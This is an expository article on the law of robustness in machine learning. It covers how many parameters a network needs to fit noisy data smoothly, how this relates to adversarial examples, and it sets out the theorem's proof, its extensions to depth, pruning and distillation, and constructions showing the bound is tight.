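# The parameter cost of smooth interpolation in neural networks

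## Fitting data, fitting it smoothly, and why model size matters

The law of robustness is a theorem in machine learning that relates the number of parameters (adjustable values) in a model to how sharply the model's output must change, somewhere, when its input changes a little. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved it in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. The theorem is relevant to an old weakness of neural networks, which can give a wrong answer after a change to the input that a person would not notice.

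### Counting parameters

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It is trained on examples, each consisting of an input and the correct answer, called a label. A training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs are close to the labels. Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of coordinates in each input, and p is the number of parameters, which the network's designer chooses. For example, MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has n = 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels, so d = 784.

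A model interpolates its training data when it passes through every point. The classical estimate is that this requires p to be about n, because each example gives one equation (the output at this input must equal this label), and n equations generally need about n unknowns. Two points in the plane fix a line, which has two parameters, a slope and a height. *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better* (Quanta Magazine, 2022) uses this example, in which the line "has memorized" the two points. Ten points need a polynomial with ten coefficients. The dimension d doesn't affect the count, because an image of 784 pixels still has one label and so gives one equation.

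Many modern networks are overparameterized, meaning they have far more parameters than the rule requires. An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) gives an idea of how much these networks can fit. The researchers replaced every label in CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with a random one and kept the training settings the same. The networks still fitted the labels perfectly. Since the labels no longer had any connection to the pictures, the networks can only have memorized them.

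Language models don't fit this pattern if one counts each token (a word or piece of a word) as a data point. The largest Llama 3.1 model has about 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, or nearly 39 tokens per parameter, according to *training tokens per parameter*, a table from the research group Epoch AI. For models whose weights anyone can download, training data per active parameter has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

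As p grows, a model's error on new data first falls, then climbs to a peak near the point where the model is just large enough to interpolate, and then falls again. This pattern, called double descent, means that statistics courses were only half right when they used to warn that a model with large p fits the noise in its training data and does badly on new data. Trefethen (2026), in *Double Descent*, shows the pattern without a neural network by fitting polynomials of rising degree to 51 evenly spaced points on a simple S-shaped curve. At degree 50, the polynomial has exactly enough coefficients to pass through every point, but it swings so wildly between them that its error exceeds ten million. At higher degrees, infinitely many polynomials pass through all the points, and a standard numerical method picks one without such wild swings, so the huge errors disappear. *From Approximation to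 Emergence* (2026) gives a similar account of neural networks, in which the fit at the threshold has no freedom to spare and is extremely sensitive to noise, while training far beyond the threshold may settle on a smoother fit. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that double descent generally does not appear when researchers scale up language models or vision transformers (a common design for image models), possibly because ordinary training already favours simple fits.

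Double descent is about average error and which fit the training procedure picks. The law of robustness is about the more basic question of whether any model of a given size can fit the data smoothly. Answering that question requires a definition of "smooth" and, when the labels are unreliable, a definition of "fit".

### Noise and steepness

Some scrawled digits could pass for a 4 or a 9, and two people will label them differently. The noise level, σ², measures the part of the variation in the labels that the inputs do not determine. It is the variance of the label for a given input, averaged over inputs. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and that for every input one of the two turns up nine times in ten. The best possible rule outputs the average label, 0.8 or −0.8, and its mean squared error is 0.36, which is σ² in this example. If a model has an error of only 0.2 on a large training set,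 it must have fitted some of the noise, because it fits the data more closely than the best possible rule does. From here on, interpolation means fitting the training data exactly, or at least with an error below σ².

In a plot of label against a single pixel's brightness, the training points might scatter around a gentle slope. One curve runs through the middle of the scatter and misses most points by a little. Another goes through every point. If two neighbouring points lie 0.01 apart and have labels 0.3 and 0.7, the second curve has to climb 0.4 over a distance of 0.01, a slope of 40. If the same two points lie a full unit apart, a slope of 0.4 is enough. The curve could still shoot up and down between them, as Trefethen's polynomial does, but the data wouldn't require it.

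The Lipschitz constant, L, puts a number on this. It is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input anywhere in the input space:

L = the largest value of |f(u) − f(v)| / ‖u − v‖ over all pairs of different inputs u and v,

where ‖u − v‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. For a function that has a gradient everywhere, L is the length of the gradient at the steepest spot, a fact that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, include in their review of the subject. A smooth model, in the sense that matters here, is one with a small L. This is a worst-case measure. A function that is flat nearly everywhere but has one cliff, in a corner where no real image will ever fall, has a large L all the same.

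L also depends on the units. Dividing every pixel value by ten makes a classifier that gives the same answers ten times as steep. The theory therefore needs a fixed scale, with inputs about 1 apart and labels between −1 and 1. If two inputs 1 apart have labels 1 and −1, any function that fits both has an L of at least 2. So a function whose L is within a small factor of 1 is as smooth as one can ask.

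High-dimensional space has room for many more points that far apart than a short line segment does. Bubeck and Sellke note that random points on a sphere of radius 1 are almost certainly all at least 1 apart if d is large and n is no more than some fixed power of d. Some function with L near 1 then passes through all the labels, whatever they are. So if a network fits such data steeply, it is not because the points are too close together.

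### Small changes that fool a classifier

Steepness matters because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets them wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, and for every network and sample they studied, they found a change that was hard to see. In one set of altered photographs, the network classified every picture as an ostrich. On handwritten digits, deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise was far less effective, since accuracy was still 51% at a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable.

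*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtly altered images, made with basic techniques more than a decade old, can mislead leading commercial models. It describes the problem as still largely unsolved.

A small Lipschitz constant rules such attacks out. Suppose a classifier assigns each input a score, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. If the score at some input has size s, moving the input a distance r changes the score by at most L × r, so the sign cannot flip as long as r is smaller than s/L. With s = 1 and L = 10, the guaranteed radius is 0.1, a tenth of the way to a typical neighbour. With L = 2, it is 0.5, or halfway. Two such neighbours with opposite labels cannot both have a larger safe radius, because their safe zones would overlap. For more than two classes, Luo and colleagues give a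 similar guarantee with radius s/(√2 × L), where s is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up.

Szegedy and colleagues computed upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the eight main layers of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, ranging from 2.75 to 11. Bounds for successive layers multiply, so together these give nearly 800,000, which makes the guaranteed radius s/L too small to be useful. But the true constant may be far below the product, and, as they pointed out, a large bound doesn't show that adversarial examples exist, even though a small one rules them out.

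In a rival account, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributed this fragility to networks behaving too much like linear functions. A linear classifier adds up hundreds of weighted pixels. If each pixel shifts slightly in the direction of its weight's sign, the shifts add up to a large change in the score, and the change grows with the number of pixels. On this view, a model can be fragile even if its output doesn't swing sharply between data points. The two accounts are compatible up to a point, since a linear function whose score changes that easily also has a large L for its scale. Goodfellow et al. also argued that deep networks, unlike linear models, can at least represent functions that resist attack, given enough units, but they thought the training procedure had to encourage resistance explicitly.

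"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used what is now the usual defence, adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to fool the model. For each pixel of a digit, the method works out whether brightening or darkening it would raise the network's error, then moves every pixel a fixed step in that direction. Clean and altered images had equal weight in training. Error on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network was also widened, from 240 units per layer to 1,600.

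Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, as one optimization problem inside another. The inner problem is to find the most damaging change to each training image within a set limit, and the outer problem is to find the parameters that minimize the error after that change. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best network for handwritten digits was right more than 89% of the time, but their best for CIFAR10 was right only 46% of the time. Networks needed significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. They explained that a boundary that merely separates the training points can be fairly simple, but one that also keeps its distance from every point may have to bend much more.

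### The law, and the question it raises

Four years later, Bubeck and Sellke's theorem gave this kind of observation a mathematical basis. For a broad range of models and data, roughly n parameters are enough to fit n noisy data points, but fitting them smoothly, with L near 1, takes roughly nd, or d times as many. For models in between, L can be no lower than about √(nd/p), so quadrupling the number of parameters p halves this lower bound on steepness.

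For MNIST, the estimated number of parameters rises from 60,000 for fitting the data to about 47 million for fitting it smoothly. With only 60,000, L would be at least about √784 = 28, and the guaranteed radius for a score of 1 would be under 0.04. These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors. They also treat every pixel as a separate dimension, but real images vary in far fewer directions, so the number of parameters needed for a smooth fit is probably much lower.

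Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the team had been studying adversarial examples when "scale imposed itself on us". An earlier paper by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured the law for two-layer networks. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) has now settled that case up to a logarithmic factor for the common types of unit.

Bubeck and Sellke raise the possibility, in a discussion they call highly speculative, that present image classifiers are fragile because they are too small. If they are right, continuing to build larger models would fix much of the problem. But the theorem is a lower bound, showing that a steep fit is unavoidable with too few parameters. Having enough parameters makes a smooth fit possible, though training may still produce a steep one. The bound also doesn't apply to a model of any size that never fits its data below the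 noise level. And L measures the steepest spot anywhere in the input space, whereas an attacker needs a steep spot close to a real input.

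## The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns n training examples drawn independently from one source, with labels between −1 and 1, and a family of models with p parameters, for example all networks of one design. Bubeck and Sellke make three assumptions:

1. No parameter is larger than some fixed power of n and d, and a small change in the parameters makes only a small change in the model's output, whatever the input.
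2. The inputs come from a distribution with a property called isoperimetry, or from a mixture of fewer than about n/log n such distributions.
3. The noise level σ² is above zero, so the inputs do not fully determine the labels.

Then, with high probability over the draw of the training data, the following holds for every model in the family at once. If the model's mean squared error on the training data is at most σ² − ε, then

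L ≥ (ε/σ) × √(nd/p),

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. Here ε is the margin by which the training error falls below the noise level. A model that fits every label exactly has ε = σ², so the factor in front becomes σ. If the labels are coin flips between +1 and −1, σ is 1. In the earlier example, where the usual label turns up nine times in ten, σ is 0.6. If only one label in a hundred is wrong, σ is about 0.2. Cleaner labels therefore weaken the bound, but they do not change how it depends on n, d and p.

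The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. "The proof is very elementary," Amin Karbasi of Yale University told Quanta Magazine. The proof combines one fact about high-dimensional geometry with a counting argument.

### Smooth functions are nearly constant in high dimensions

On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, a point's height above the equator runs from −1 to 1, and every height is equally likely for a random point on the surface. So 90% of points are more than 0.1 above or below the equator. In 1,000 dimensions, the height is one of 1,000 coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so its typical size is only about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. Fewer than 2% of points are more than 0.1 above or below the equator, and fewer than one in 10^50 are more than 0.5 above or below it.

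Height has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and is close to zero on nearly all of this sphere. Any smooth function is likewise close to a single value on nearly all of the sphere, though that value need not be zero. This follows from an isoperimetric inequality that Paul Lévy obtained in 1919. It shows that, of all regions covering half the sphere, a hemisphere grows least when every point within a distance t is added to it. In 1,000 dimensions, a hemisphere widened by 0.1 covers more than 99% of the sphere, so any other region that covers half the sphere must do so too when widened by the same amount. One such region is the half where a function f, with Lipschitz constant L, is at or below its median. More than 99% of points lie within 0.1 of that region, and at those points f exceeds its median by at most 0.1 × L. The same argument, applied to the half where f is at or above its median, shows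 that f rarely falls far below it.

Klartag (2025), in *Isoperimetric inequalities in high-dimensional convex sets*, gives the general inequality. The share of the sphere on which f differs from its average by t or more is at most C × exp(−c × d × (t/L)²), where C and c are constants that do not depend on f or d. Bodmann (2010), in the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Measures and Geometry*, describes the wider phenomenon informally, saying that any well-behaved function on a high-dimensional space is almost constant.

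Isoperimetry, as the theorem uses the word, is this property turned into a condition on the inputs. A distribution satisfies it with constant c if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 × exp(−d t² / (2 c L²)),

where E f is the average of f over the distribution. In other words, the outputs of f typically stay within about L × √(c/d) of their average. For a normal (bell-curve) distribution in d dimensions, scaled so that inputs have a typical length of 1, c = 1.

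A function that outputs +1 on about half the inputs and −1 on the rest has a spread of about 1, so its L must be around √d. Height multiplied by √d is a function of this sort. A function with L near 1 stays within a few hundredths of its average almost everywhere, and can reach +1 or −1 only in rare places. It can fit random labels only if those rare places coincide with the training points, and the proof shows that arranging this takes many parameters.

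A smooth fit needs extra parameters because a smooth function chosen without looking at the data almost never has the right values at the training points. Quanta Magazine instead attributed the need to the large distances between random points on a sphere, but those distances make a smooth fit easier.

### Fitting below the noise level means matching the noise

Write g(x) for the average label at input x. Each label is then y = g(x) + z, where z is noise with an average of zero at every x. For a model f, the squared error at one training point is

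(f − y)² = (f − g)² − 2z(f − g) + z².

Averaged over the training set, the left side is at most σ² − ε, because the model's training error is at least ε below the noise level. On the right, the average of z² is close to σ² in a large sample, and the average of (f − g)² cannot be negative. So the average of z(f − g) must be at least about ε/2.

The noise in a particular sample may be a little below σ², so the proof must allow for this. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, re-proves the theorem with explicit constants and shows that a weaker form of isoperimetry is enough for models that are not too large. In that proof, if the sample's noise falls short of σ² by no more than ε/4, the average of z(f − g) is at least 3ε/8.

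The function g depends only on the source of the data, so its product with the noise z averages to nearly zero across many examples. The average of z × f(x) must therefore be well above zero, which means the model's outputs are correlated with the noise. This is Lemma 2.1 in Bubeck and Sellke.

In the example with σ² = 0.36, a model with a training error of 0.2 has ε = 0.16, so the average product of its outputs and the noise has to be about 0.08, or 0.06 with Peter's allowance. If the model ignored the noise, this average would be near zero.

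### One function, then all of them

Suppose the labels are coin flips, and choose a function f before drawing any data. If the average of f is zero or less, f can output 1 only where it exceeds its average by at least 1. Isoperimetry limits the probability of such an input to 2 × exp(−d/(2cL²)). With d = 1,000, c = 1 and L² = 10, this bound is about 4 × 10^−22. About n/2 of the training points have the label +1, and f must output 1 at all of them. Because the points are independent, the probabilities multiply. Leaving out constants, the probability that f fits all the labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). If the average of f is above zero, the same argument applies to the points with label −1.

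This argument has a small gap, because all n labels might be −1, and then the constant function −1 fits them perfectly with L = 0. The chance of this is 1 in 2^n, which is tiny but can be far larger than exp(−nd/L²). Because this event depends only on the labels and not on f, the proof can set aside all such unlikely samples once, before it considers any particular function.

For other kinds of noise, the calculation uses the correlation between f and the noise. The constant part of f contributes almost nothing, since the noise averages to about zero. At each training point, the rest of f typically has size L/√d, and it multiplies noise of size σ. A sum of n such products with random signs typically has size σL × √(n/d). For f to fit below the noise level, the sum has to reach about nε/2, which is (ε/σ) × √(nd)/(2L) times its typical size. The chance that a sum of many independent terms reaches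 k times its typical size falls roughly like exp(−k²/2). Again leaving out constants, the probability is about exp(−(ε/σ)² × nd/L²), which is the source of the factor ε/σ in the theorem.

A trained network isn't a function that someone chose in advance, since training selects it after seeing the labels. The standard remedy is a union bound: the chance that at least one of N functions fits the data is no more than N times the largest chance for a single function. For coin-flip labels, that is at most N × exp(−nd/L²), which is negligible whenever log N is well below nd/L². So if any of the N functions fits the data and has Lipschitz constant L, then almost certainly log N is at least about nd/L², or

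L ≥ √(nd / log N).

This covers every function on the list at once, so it holds however training picks one, even with a better optimizer or more computing time.

But a network's parameters vary continuously, so the family contains infinitely many functions. The last step therefore replaces the continuous range of parameters with a finite grid. Let W be the width of the range in which the parameters lie, and J the largest ratio of change in output to change in parameters. Peter spaces the grid points ε/(16J) apart. Moving the parameters to a nearby grid point then changes the output by at most ε/16 at any input and raises the training error by at most ε/2, so the error stays below the noise level. The move could also make the function slightly steeper, so Peter, like Bubeck and Sellke, chooses grid points only from parameters whose functions have a Lipschitz constant of at most L.

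Such a grid has at most (48WJ/ε)^p points. The exponent is p because the range of possible values multiplies once for each parameter. Therefore

log N ≤ p × log(48WJ/ε),

which is p apart from the logarithm. Putting this into the previous inequality gives the law, L ≥ √(nd/p) up to logarithms.

The logarithm can noticeably weaken the bound. If W and J are each a million and ε is 1, it is about 31, and because it is under the square root, it lowers the bound by a factor of about 5.6. But it grows slowly, so making J a thousand times larger adds only 7 to it. The theorem can therefore allow large weights, but not unlimited ones, because no finite grid would be fine enough for those.

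In their abstract, Bubeck and Sellke also present the result as a generalization bound, a limit on how much better a model can do on training data than on new data. Ordinary parameter counting rules out fitting noise only when p is well below n. If every function in the family has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, the same proof rules it out for p up to about nd/L². So a family of smooth functions can have many more parameters than data points and still be unable to memorize random labels.

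### A worked example

For n = 100,000 training points with coin-flip labels in d = 1,000 dimensions, nd = 10^8. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a model that fits all the labels has the following minimum steepness.

| Parameters p | Parameters per training point | L at least about |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 32 |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The middle row shows how the number of functions trades off against the probability that each one fits. With L = 2, a single function fits these labels with a probability of about exp(−25,000,000), because nd/L² = 10^8/4. A model with ten million parameters gives a grid of about exp(10,000,000) functions. Multiplying the two gives exp(−15,000,000), so almost certainly none of them fits. With L = 5, the probability for a single function rises to about exp(−4,000,000), and the product is about exp(6,000,000). The argument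 then no longer rules out a fit, but it doesn't prove that one exists, since a union bound can only exclude.

The bound is uninformative in the bottom row. Random points on this sphere are about 1.4 apart, so fitting two neighbours with opposite labels requires an L of about 1.4, however many parameters the model has. Beyond 10^8 parameters, the formula gives a value below 1, which is weaker than this requirement.

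These numbers show how steepness scales with size, but they are not guarantees. With Peter's constants, the lower bound for a perfect fit of coin-flip labels is at most √(nd/p)/1,000. In the top row, that is about 0.03 instead of 32. Any fit is at least that steep, so the bound rules out nothing. The proved bound can exceed 1 only if nd/p exceeds a million. Bubeck and Sellke's constants are nearly the same, and Peter does not claim that either set is the best possible. The constants are large because each step of the proof was kept simple, and the true ones may be much closer to 1.

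An earlier experiment supports the scaling for small networks. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, first conjectured the law in the form L ≥ √(n/k), up to a constant, for a two-layer network with k units. Each unit has about d weights, so p is about kd, and the two formulas agree. Such a network needs only about n/d units to memorize random labels, but about n units to do it smoothly. They trained networks of both sizes on random data and recorded the largest gradient at several random inputs. With n units, it stayed roughly constant as d grew. With 10n/d units, it grew roughly in proportion to √d, as the formula predicts. The largest gradient at a few random inputs can only underestimate L, so the experiment tests the trend but not the values.

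### Depth and shared weights

Networks with many layers complicate the grid. A small change to a weight in an early layer passes through every later layer on its way to the output, and each layer may enlarge it. If a layer can multiply a change by up to B, then D layers can multiply it by up to B^D. The sensitivity J may therefore grow exponentially with depth, and its logarithm grows in proportion to D. For networks of depth D, Bubeck and Sellke obtain

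L ≥ √(nd/(Dp)),

again up to constants and logarithms. At a depth of 100, the bound is ten times lower than before. For the network with ten million parameters in the example, it would fall from 3.2 to 0.32 and give no information.

This loss comes from assuming that every layer enlarges changes as much as its weights could allow. Bubeck and Sellke also give a finer version of the bound that uses the layers' actual norms, where a layer's norm is the most its weights can stretch a change. This version replaces D with the logarithm of the product of the norms. If that product is no larger than a fixed power of n and d, the factor D disappears and the bound is √(nd/p) again.

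The bounds for AlexNet's eight main layers multiply to nearly 800,000, whose logarithm is about 14. If one knew only that each layer's norm was below a million, the logarithm of the product could be as large as 110. So depth alone does not exempt a network from the law. An exception would need layers that multiply changes enormously, and such a network has no obvious way to be smooth, since the later layers would have to cancel what the earlier ones had enlarged.

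Many image models use convolutional layers, which apply one set of small filters at every position in an image. A layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3-by-3 filters has 36,864 weights. Without sharing, a layer that did the same work at 32 by 32 positions would need 37.7 million. The parameter count in the law is 36,864, because the grid only has to cover numbers that can vary independently. Reusing a weight 1,024 times can make the output up to 1,024 times more sensitive to it, which raises J by at most the same factor and adds at most 7 to the logarithm.

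Sharing weights therefore saves memory but raises the minimum steepness of a layer that has to fit noise, because for the same n and d, the convolutional layer has a much smaller p than an equivalent layer without sharing. The known result is weaker when the weights can be any size. For networks with one hidden layer, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* proves a bound that counts each filter once for every position where the network applies it.

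### Pruned and distilled networks

Engineers often shrink a network after training by pruning it, which means setting most of its weights to zero. The law still applies to a pruned network if it fits the noise. Training a very large network until it fits the data smoothly and then removing 95% of the weights therefore can't produce a network that still fits the noise smoothly with fewer weights than the law requires.

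Pruning adds only the choice of which weights to keep. Suppose a network has p = 100 million weights and pruning keeps s = 5 million of them. The logarithm of the number of ways to choose those weights is about 4s. The grid for the values of the kept weights contributes about 31s, in the earlier illustration with W and J at a million, so the total rises to about 35s. The bound for the pruned network is therefore close to √(nd/s), about the same as for a network with five million parameters. With n = 100,000 and d = 1,000, the formula requires an L of at least about 1 for the full network and about 4.5 for the pruned one.

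*No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) refines this count by replacing p with an effective parameter count, which is the number of surviving weights plus the mutual information between the training data and the mask, the pattern that records which weights survive. The mask is included because, when it depends on the data, it acts like an extra set of on/off parameters. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing the data narrows down the mask. It is zero for a mask picked at random before training, so only the surviving weights count. If the data determine the mask completely, it can reach about 5.7 bits per surviving weight when 5% of weights survive, and about 8 bits when 1% do.

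Kumar and colleagues replace the union bound, which has to allow for every function that training might have selected, with a result from information theory that allows only for how strongly the selection depends on the data. A function selected independently of the data is no more likely to match the noise than one fixed in advance, however large the family. Fitting below the noise level requires matching the noise, so the selected function must carry a lot of information about the data, in its surviving weights or in its mask.

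Kumar and colleagues use this to explain a puzzle about pruning. Before training, a full network already contains small subnetworks, called lottery tickets, that can be trained to the full network's accuracy. But the reliable method for finding them trains the full network repeatedly, so it doesn't save any training. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which methods that prune before training did barely better than random pruning. Their explanation is that training puts information about the data into the mask (the choice of which weights to keep), so two networks with the same number of weights can differ in effective size. In their experiments, the subnetworks found by training the full network had more capacity than equally sparse ones pruned at the start.

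This is plausible, but it goes further than the theorem. The theorem limits how smoothly a sparse network can fit noise, while lottery tickets are about accuracy. Kumar and colleagues must also assume that a network has to fit smoothly to do well on new data, and they say only that smooth fitting is presumably a prerequisite. The theorem also doesn't show how much information the masks from any particular pruning method contain. Kumar and colleagues could estimate this only where the calculation was manageable.

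Distillation, another way to shrink a network, trains a small network (the student) to copy the outputs of a large one (the teacher). The law still applies to the student, because it holds for every member of a family with few parameters, whatever procedure produced it. This is true even if the teacher is smooth and its outputs are easier to learn from than the original labels, as they often are. Trying many student designs and keeping the one that suits the data best adds the logarithm of the number of designs to log N. For a million designs, that is about 14, which is negligible compared with a parameter count in the millions.

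A student can be both small and smooth if it does not fit the noise. It might reproduce the teacher's general behaviour without fitting the mislabelled examples, in which case its training error stays at or above σ² and the law does not apply. The same is true of a pruned network that no longer fits the mislabelled examples. The law excludes a small network that stays smooth and still fits the noise.

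### The steepest point and the average

The theorem would be false with the average squared gradient in place of L². That version would be stronger, since L is a worst-case measure, but a model can interpolate its data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small.

Bubeck and colleagues construct a smooth interpolating network with one unit for each training point on the sphere. The unit for training point x₁ outputs zero until the inner product of the input with x₁ (a measure of how closely their directions agree, equal to 1 if they coincide) exceeds 0.9. Its output then rises linearly with slope 10, reaching 1 at x₁ itself. The network multiplies each unit's output by the label of its training point and adds up the results, which fits every label exactly. In high dimensions the regions where different units are active almost certainly do not overlap, so L is at most 10.

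The function is flat outside those regions, and in 1,000 dimensions each region covers less than one part in 10^360 of the sphere. Even with 100,000 regions and a squared gradient of up to 100 inside each, the average squared gradient is below 10^−350. Since the network has about nd parameters, a law that applied to the average squared gradient would have required a value near 1.

Smaller networks can do the same. Bubeck and colleagues also construct networks in which each unit handles a group of m training points with the same label. These networks have fewer parameters, so the law requires them to be steeper, with L at least about √m. But if d is large enough compared with m, each unit is still inactive on all but an exponentially small part of the sphere, so a random input will almost never land where the network is steep.

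The steep places in these networks are right beside the training points. The output keeps the sign of the label until about 0.45 from a training point, where it falls to zero. At a new input, the output is almost certainly zero, so the network doesn't classify it. A tiny average gradient is therefore no evidence that a classifier is useful or robust.

The proof also limits where the steep places can be. As Peter points out, it uses only distances within the space that the inputs occupy. If all inputs lie on a sphere, the same lower bound holds when L is measured only between points on the sphere. The steepness that the law requires must therefore occur on the sphere.

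## How few parameters suffice, and why weight size matters

For random data, the lower bound in the previous section is tight up to constant and logarithmic factors. Bubeck and Sellke describe functions that fit every label with L of order √(nd/p), for almost any p between n and nd.

### One bump per training point

The function is zero almost everywhere and has a bump at each training point:

f(x) = y₁ × g(‖x − x₁‖) + … + yₙ × g(‖x − xₙ‖).

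Here g gives the shape of a bump. It equals 1 at distance zero and falls to 0 at some radius. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost certainly all at least 1 apart, so bumps of radius ½ do not overlap. At each training point only that point's own bump is above zero, and f equals the label exactly. Each bump falls from 1 to 0 over a distance of ½, so L is 2. (Bubeck and Sellke use a radius of 1. The fit is still exact, but neighbouring bumps can overlap, which makes L harder to read off.)

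Writing this function down takes n(d + 1) numbers: d coordinates and one label for each of the n training points. For MNIST, that is about 47 million, the figure given earlier. The d-fold increase that the law requires raises the parameter count only to nd, the number of values in the training inputs, so a model of that size can store a copy of every input.

Like the network with one unit per training point in the previous section, this function is a smoothed lookup table. But it shows that the law can't be strengthened to require many more than nd parameters for a smooth fit.

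### Storing fewer coordinates

A smaller model can store only q of the d coordinates of each training point and ignore the rest. It then has about qn parameters, so q = p/n.

Ignoring coordinates brings points closer together. The squared distance between two random points is spread about evenly over all d coordinates, so keeping only q of them leaves a fraction q/d of it and multiplies the distance by √(q/d). The bumps have to be narrower by the same factor, which makes them steeper by a factor of √(d/q). Since q = p/n, this equals √(nd/p), the expression in the law.

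With n = 100,000, d = 1,000 and p = 10,000,000, the model stores q = 100 coordinates per point, and √(1,000/100) is about 3.2, as in the earlier table. The real bumps are steeper because they must not overlap even at the two closest points. Two typical points are 1.4 apart in all 1,000 coordinates and 0.45 apart in 100 of them, but the closest of the five billion pairs is only about 0.26 apart in those 100. Bumps with a radius of one-eighth fit into that gap and have a slope of 8, so ten million parameters are enough for L = 8. Any exact fit needs an L of at least 1.4, so the smallest L possible with this many parameters is between 1.4 and 8.

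The construction stops working when q falls to about log n, which is 12 here, because some points then nearly coincide in the coordinates that remain. It also relies on choosing the coordinates before seeing the data. This is harmless for random points, which vary equally in every direction, but would work poorly for handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are nearly always black.

### What one enormous number can hold

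All the parameters in these constructions are of ordinary size. The theorem assumes that parameters are bounded because the grid in its proof would otherwise be infinite. Bubeck and Sellke show that some limit on parameter size is necessary.

The simplest example is a numbered list of smooth functions, long enough that every smooth function is close to one on the list. The model has a single parameter, a, and computes function number a. With p = 1, the formula √(nd/p) would require an L of 10,000 in the running example. Yet some function on the list fits all 100,000 labels closely with L near 2.

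The parameter a has to be enormous because, by the union bound, the list needs at least about exp(nd/L²) functions before one of them is likely to fit. For L = 2, that number has about 11 million digits, ignoring constants. The information that would normally be spread over millions of parameters is now in the digits of one. So p matters in the law because it limits how much information a model can hold, provided each parameter holds a modest amount. The effective parameter count that Kumar and colleagues use for pruned networks follows the same logic.

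A numbered list is not a neural network, so one might hope that the law survives for networks with weights of any size. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network for which it fails:

1. They sort the points of the sphere by the signs of their coordinates, which divides it into 2^d cells. If n is at most 2^d/100, at least three-quarters of the random training points almost certainly have a cell to themselves and lie clear of its edges.
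2. They consider every way of giving each cell a label of +1 or −1. There are 2^(2^d) ways, and at least one of them is right for all the points that are alone in their cells.
3. They turn each of these labellings into a continuous function, which changes from one label to the other across a strip about 1/(50 × d^1.5) wide. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore at most about 100 × d^1.5.
4. The network's one adjustable parameter selects a function from this collection.

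In 50 dimensions, this works for up to 11 trillion training points. With p = 1, the formula would require an L of about 24 million, but the network's L is at most about 35,000. The network's single parameter can have 340 trillion digits.

The network is extremely artificial. Each unit in a neural network applies a fixed activation function to a weighted sum of its inputs. A theorem of Kolmogorov and Arnold from the 1950s shows that any continuous function of d variables can be built from additions and functions of one variable. Bubeck and Sellke apply the theorem to each of the 2^(2^d) functions and lay the resulting one-variable functions end to end along the number line to form the network's activation function. The activation function therefore contains a solution for every possible labelling before any data are given. Bubeck and Sellke write that they do not know how to describe this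 activation function explicitly.

Most real networks use a far simpler activation function, ReLU, which outputs zero for a negative input and leaves a positive input unchanged. ReLU networks can also extract information from the digits of a large weight. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), one weight contains binary codes for the training inputs, one after another, and a second weight contains their labels in the same order. A very deep network, only 12 units wide, compares the input's code with each stored code in turn and outputs the matching label. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) uses the same method in networks that also keep the label constant near each training point. But neither construction guarantees a small Lipschitz constant, and Bubeck and Sellke leave open whether ReLU networks with huge weights can violate the law.

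The loophole doesn't exist on an ordinary computer, because a 16-bit parameter can take at most 65,536 values. So p parameters give at most 65,536^p different functions, and log N is at most about 11p. The union bound applies directly to this finite list, without a grid or any assumption about how sensitive the output is to the parameters, so the loss from depth in the previous section also disappears.

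### Two layers with weights of any size

Bubeck and colleagues conjectured in 2020 that a two-layer network with k units needs an L of at least about √(n/k) to fit random labels. The conjecture sets no limit on the weights and allows any Lipschitz activation function. The general theorem of 2021 did not settle it, because the theorem assumes bounded weights, and the three-layer example gave reason to doubt that this assumption could be dropped.

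Bubeck and colleagues proved several weaker versions of the conjecture. One gives L ≥ √(d/k), up to a constant, when n is at least d. A network with k units responds to its input only along k directions, one per unit. Two random points are about 1.4 apart, but along those directions they typically differ by only about 1.4 × √(k/d). If they have opposite labels, the output has to change by 2 over that short distance. Training can fit the directions to the data, but no choice of k directions separates most of the pairs well. The argument works for any activation function. However, the bound doesn't grow with n, so it matches the conjecture only when n is close to d. For n = 100,000, d = 1,000 and k = 100, it gives about 3 instead of the conjectured 32.

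They also proved the conjectured rate for polynomial activation functions of degree r, when n is about d^r and the network is about as small as fitting allows. Another result covers networks of every width, but it replaces L with the product of the two layers' norms. As with AlexNet, this product is an upper bound on L and may be far larger.

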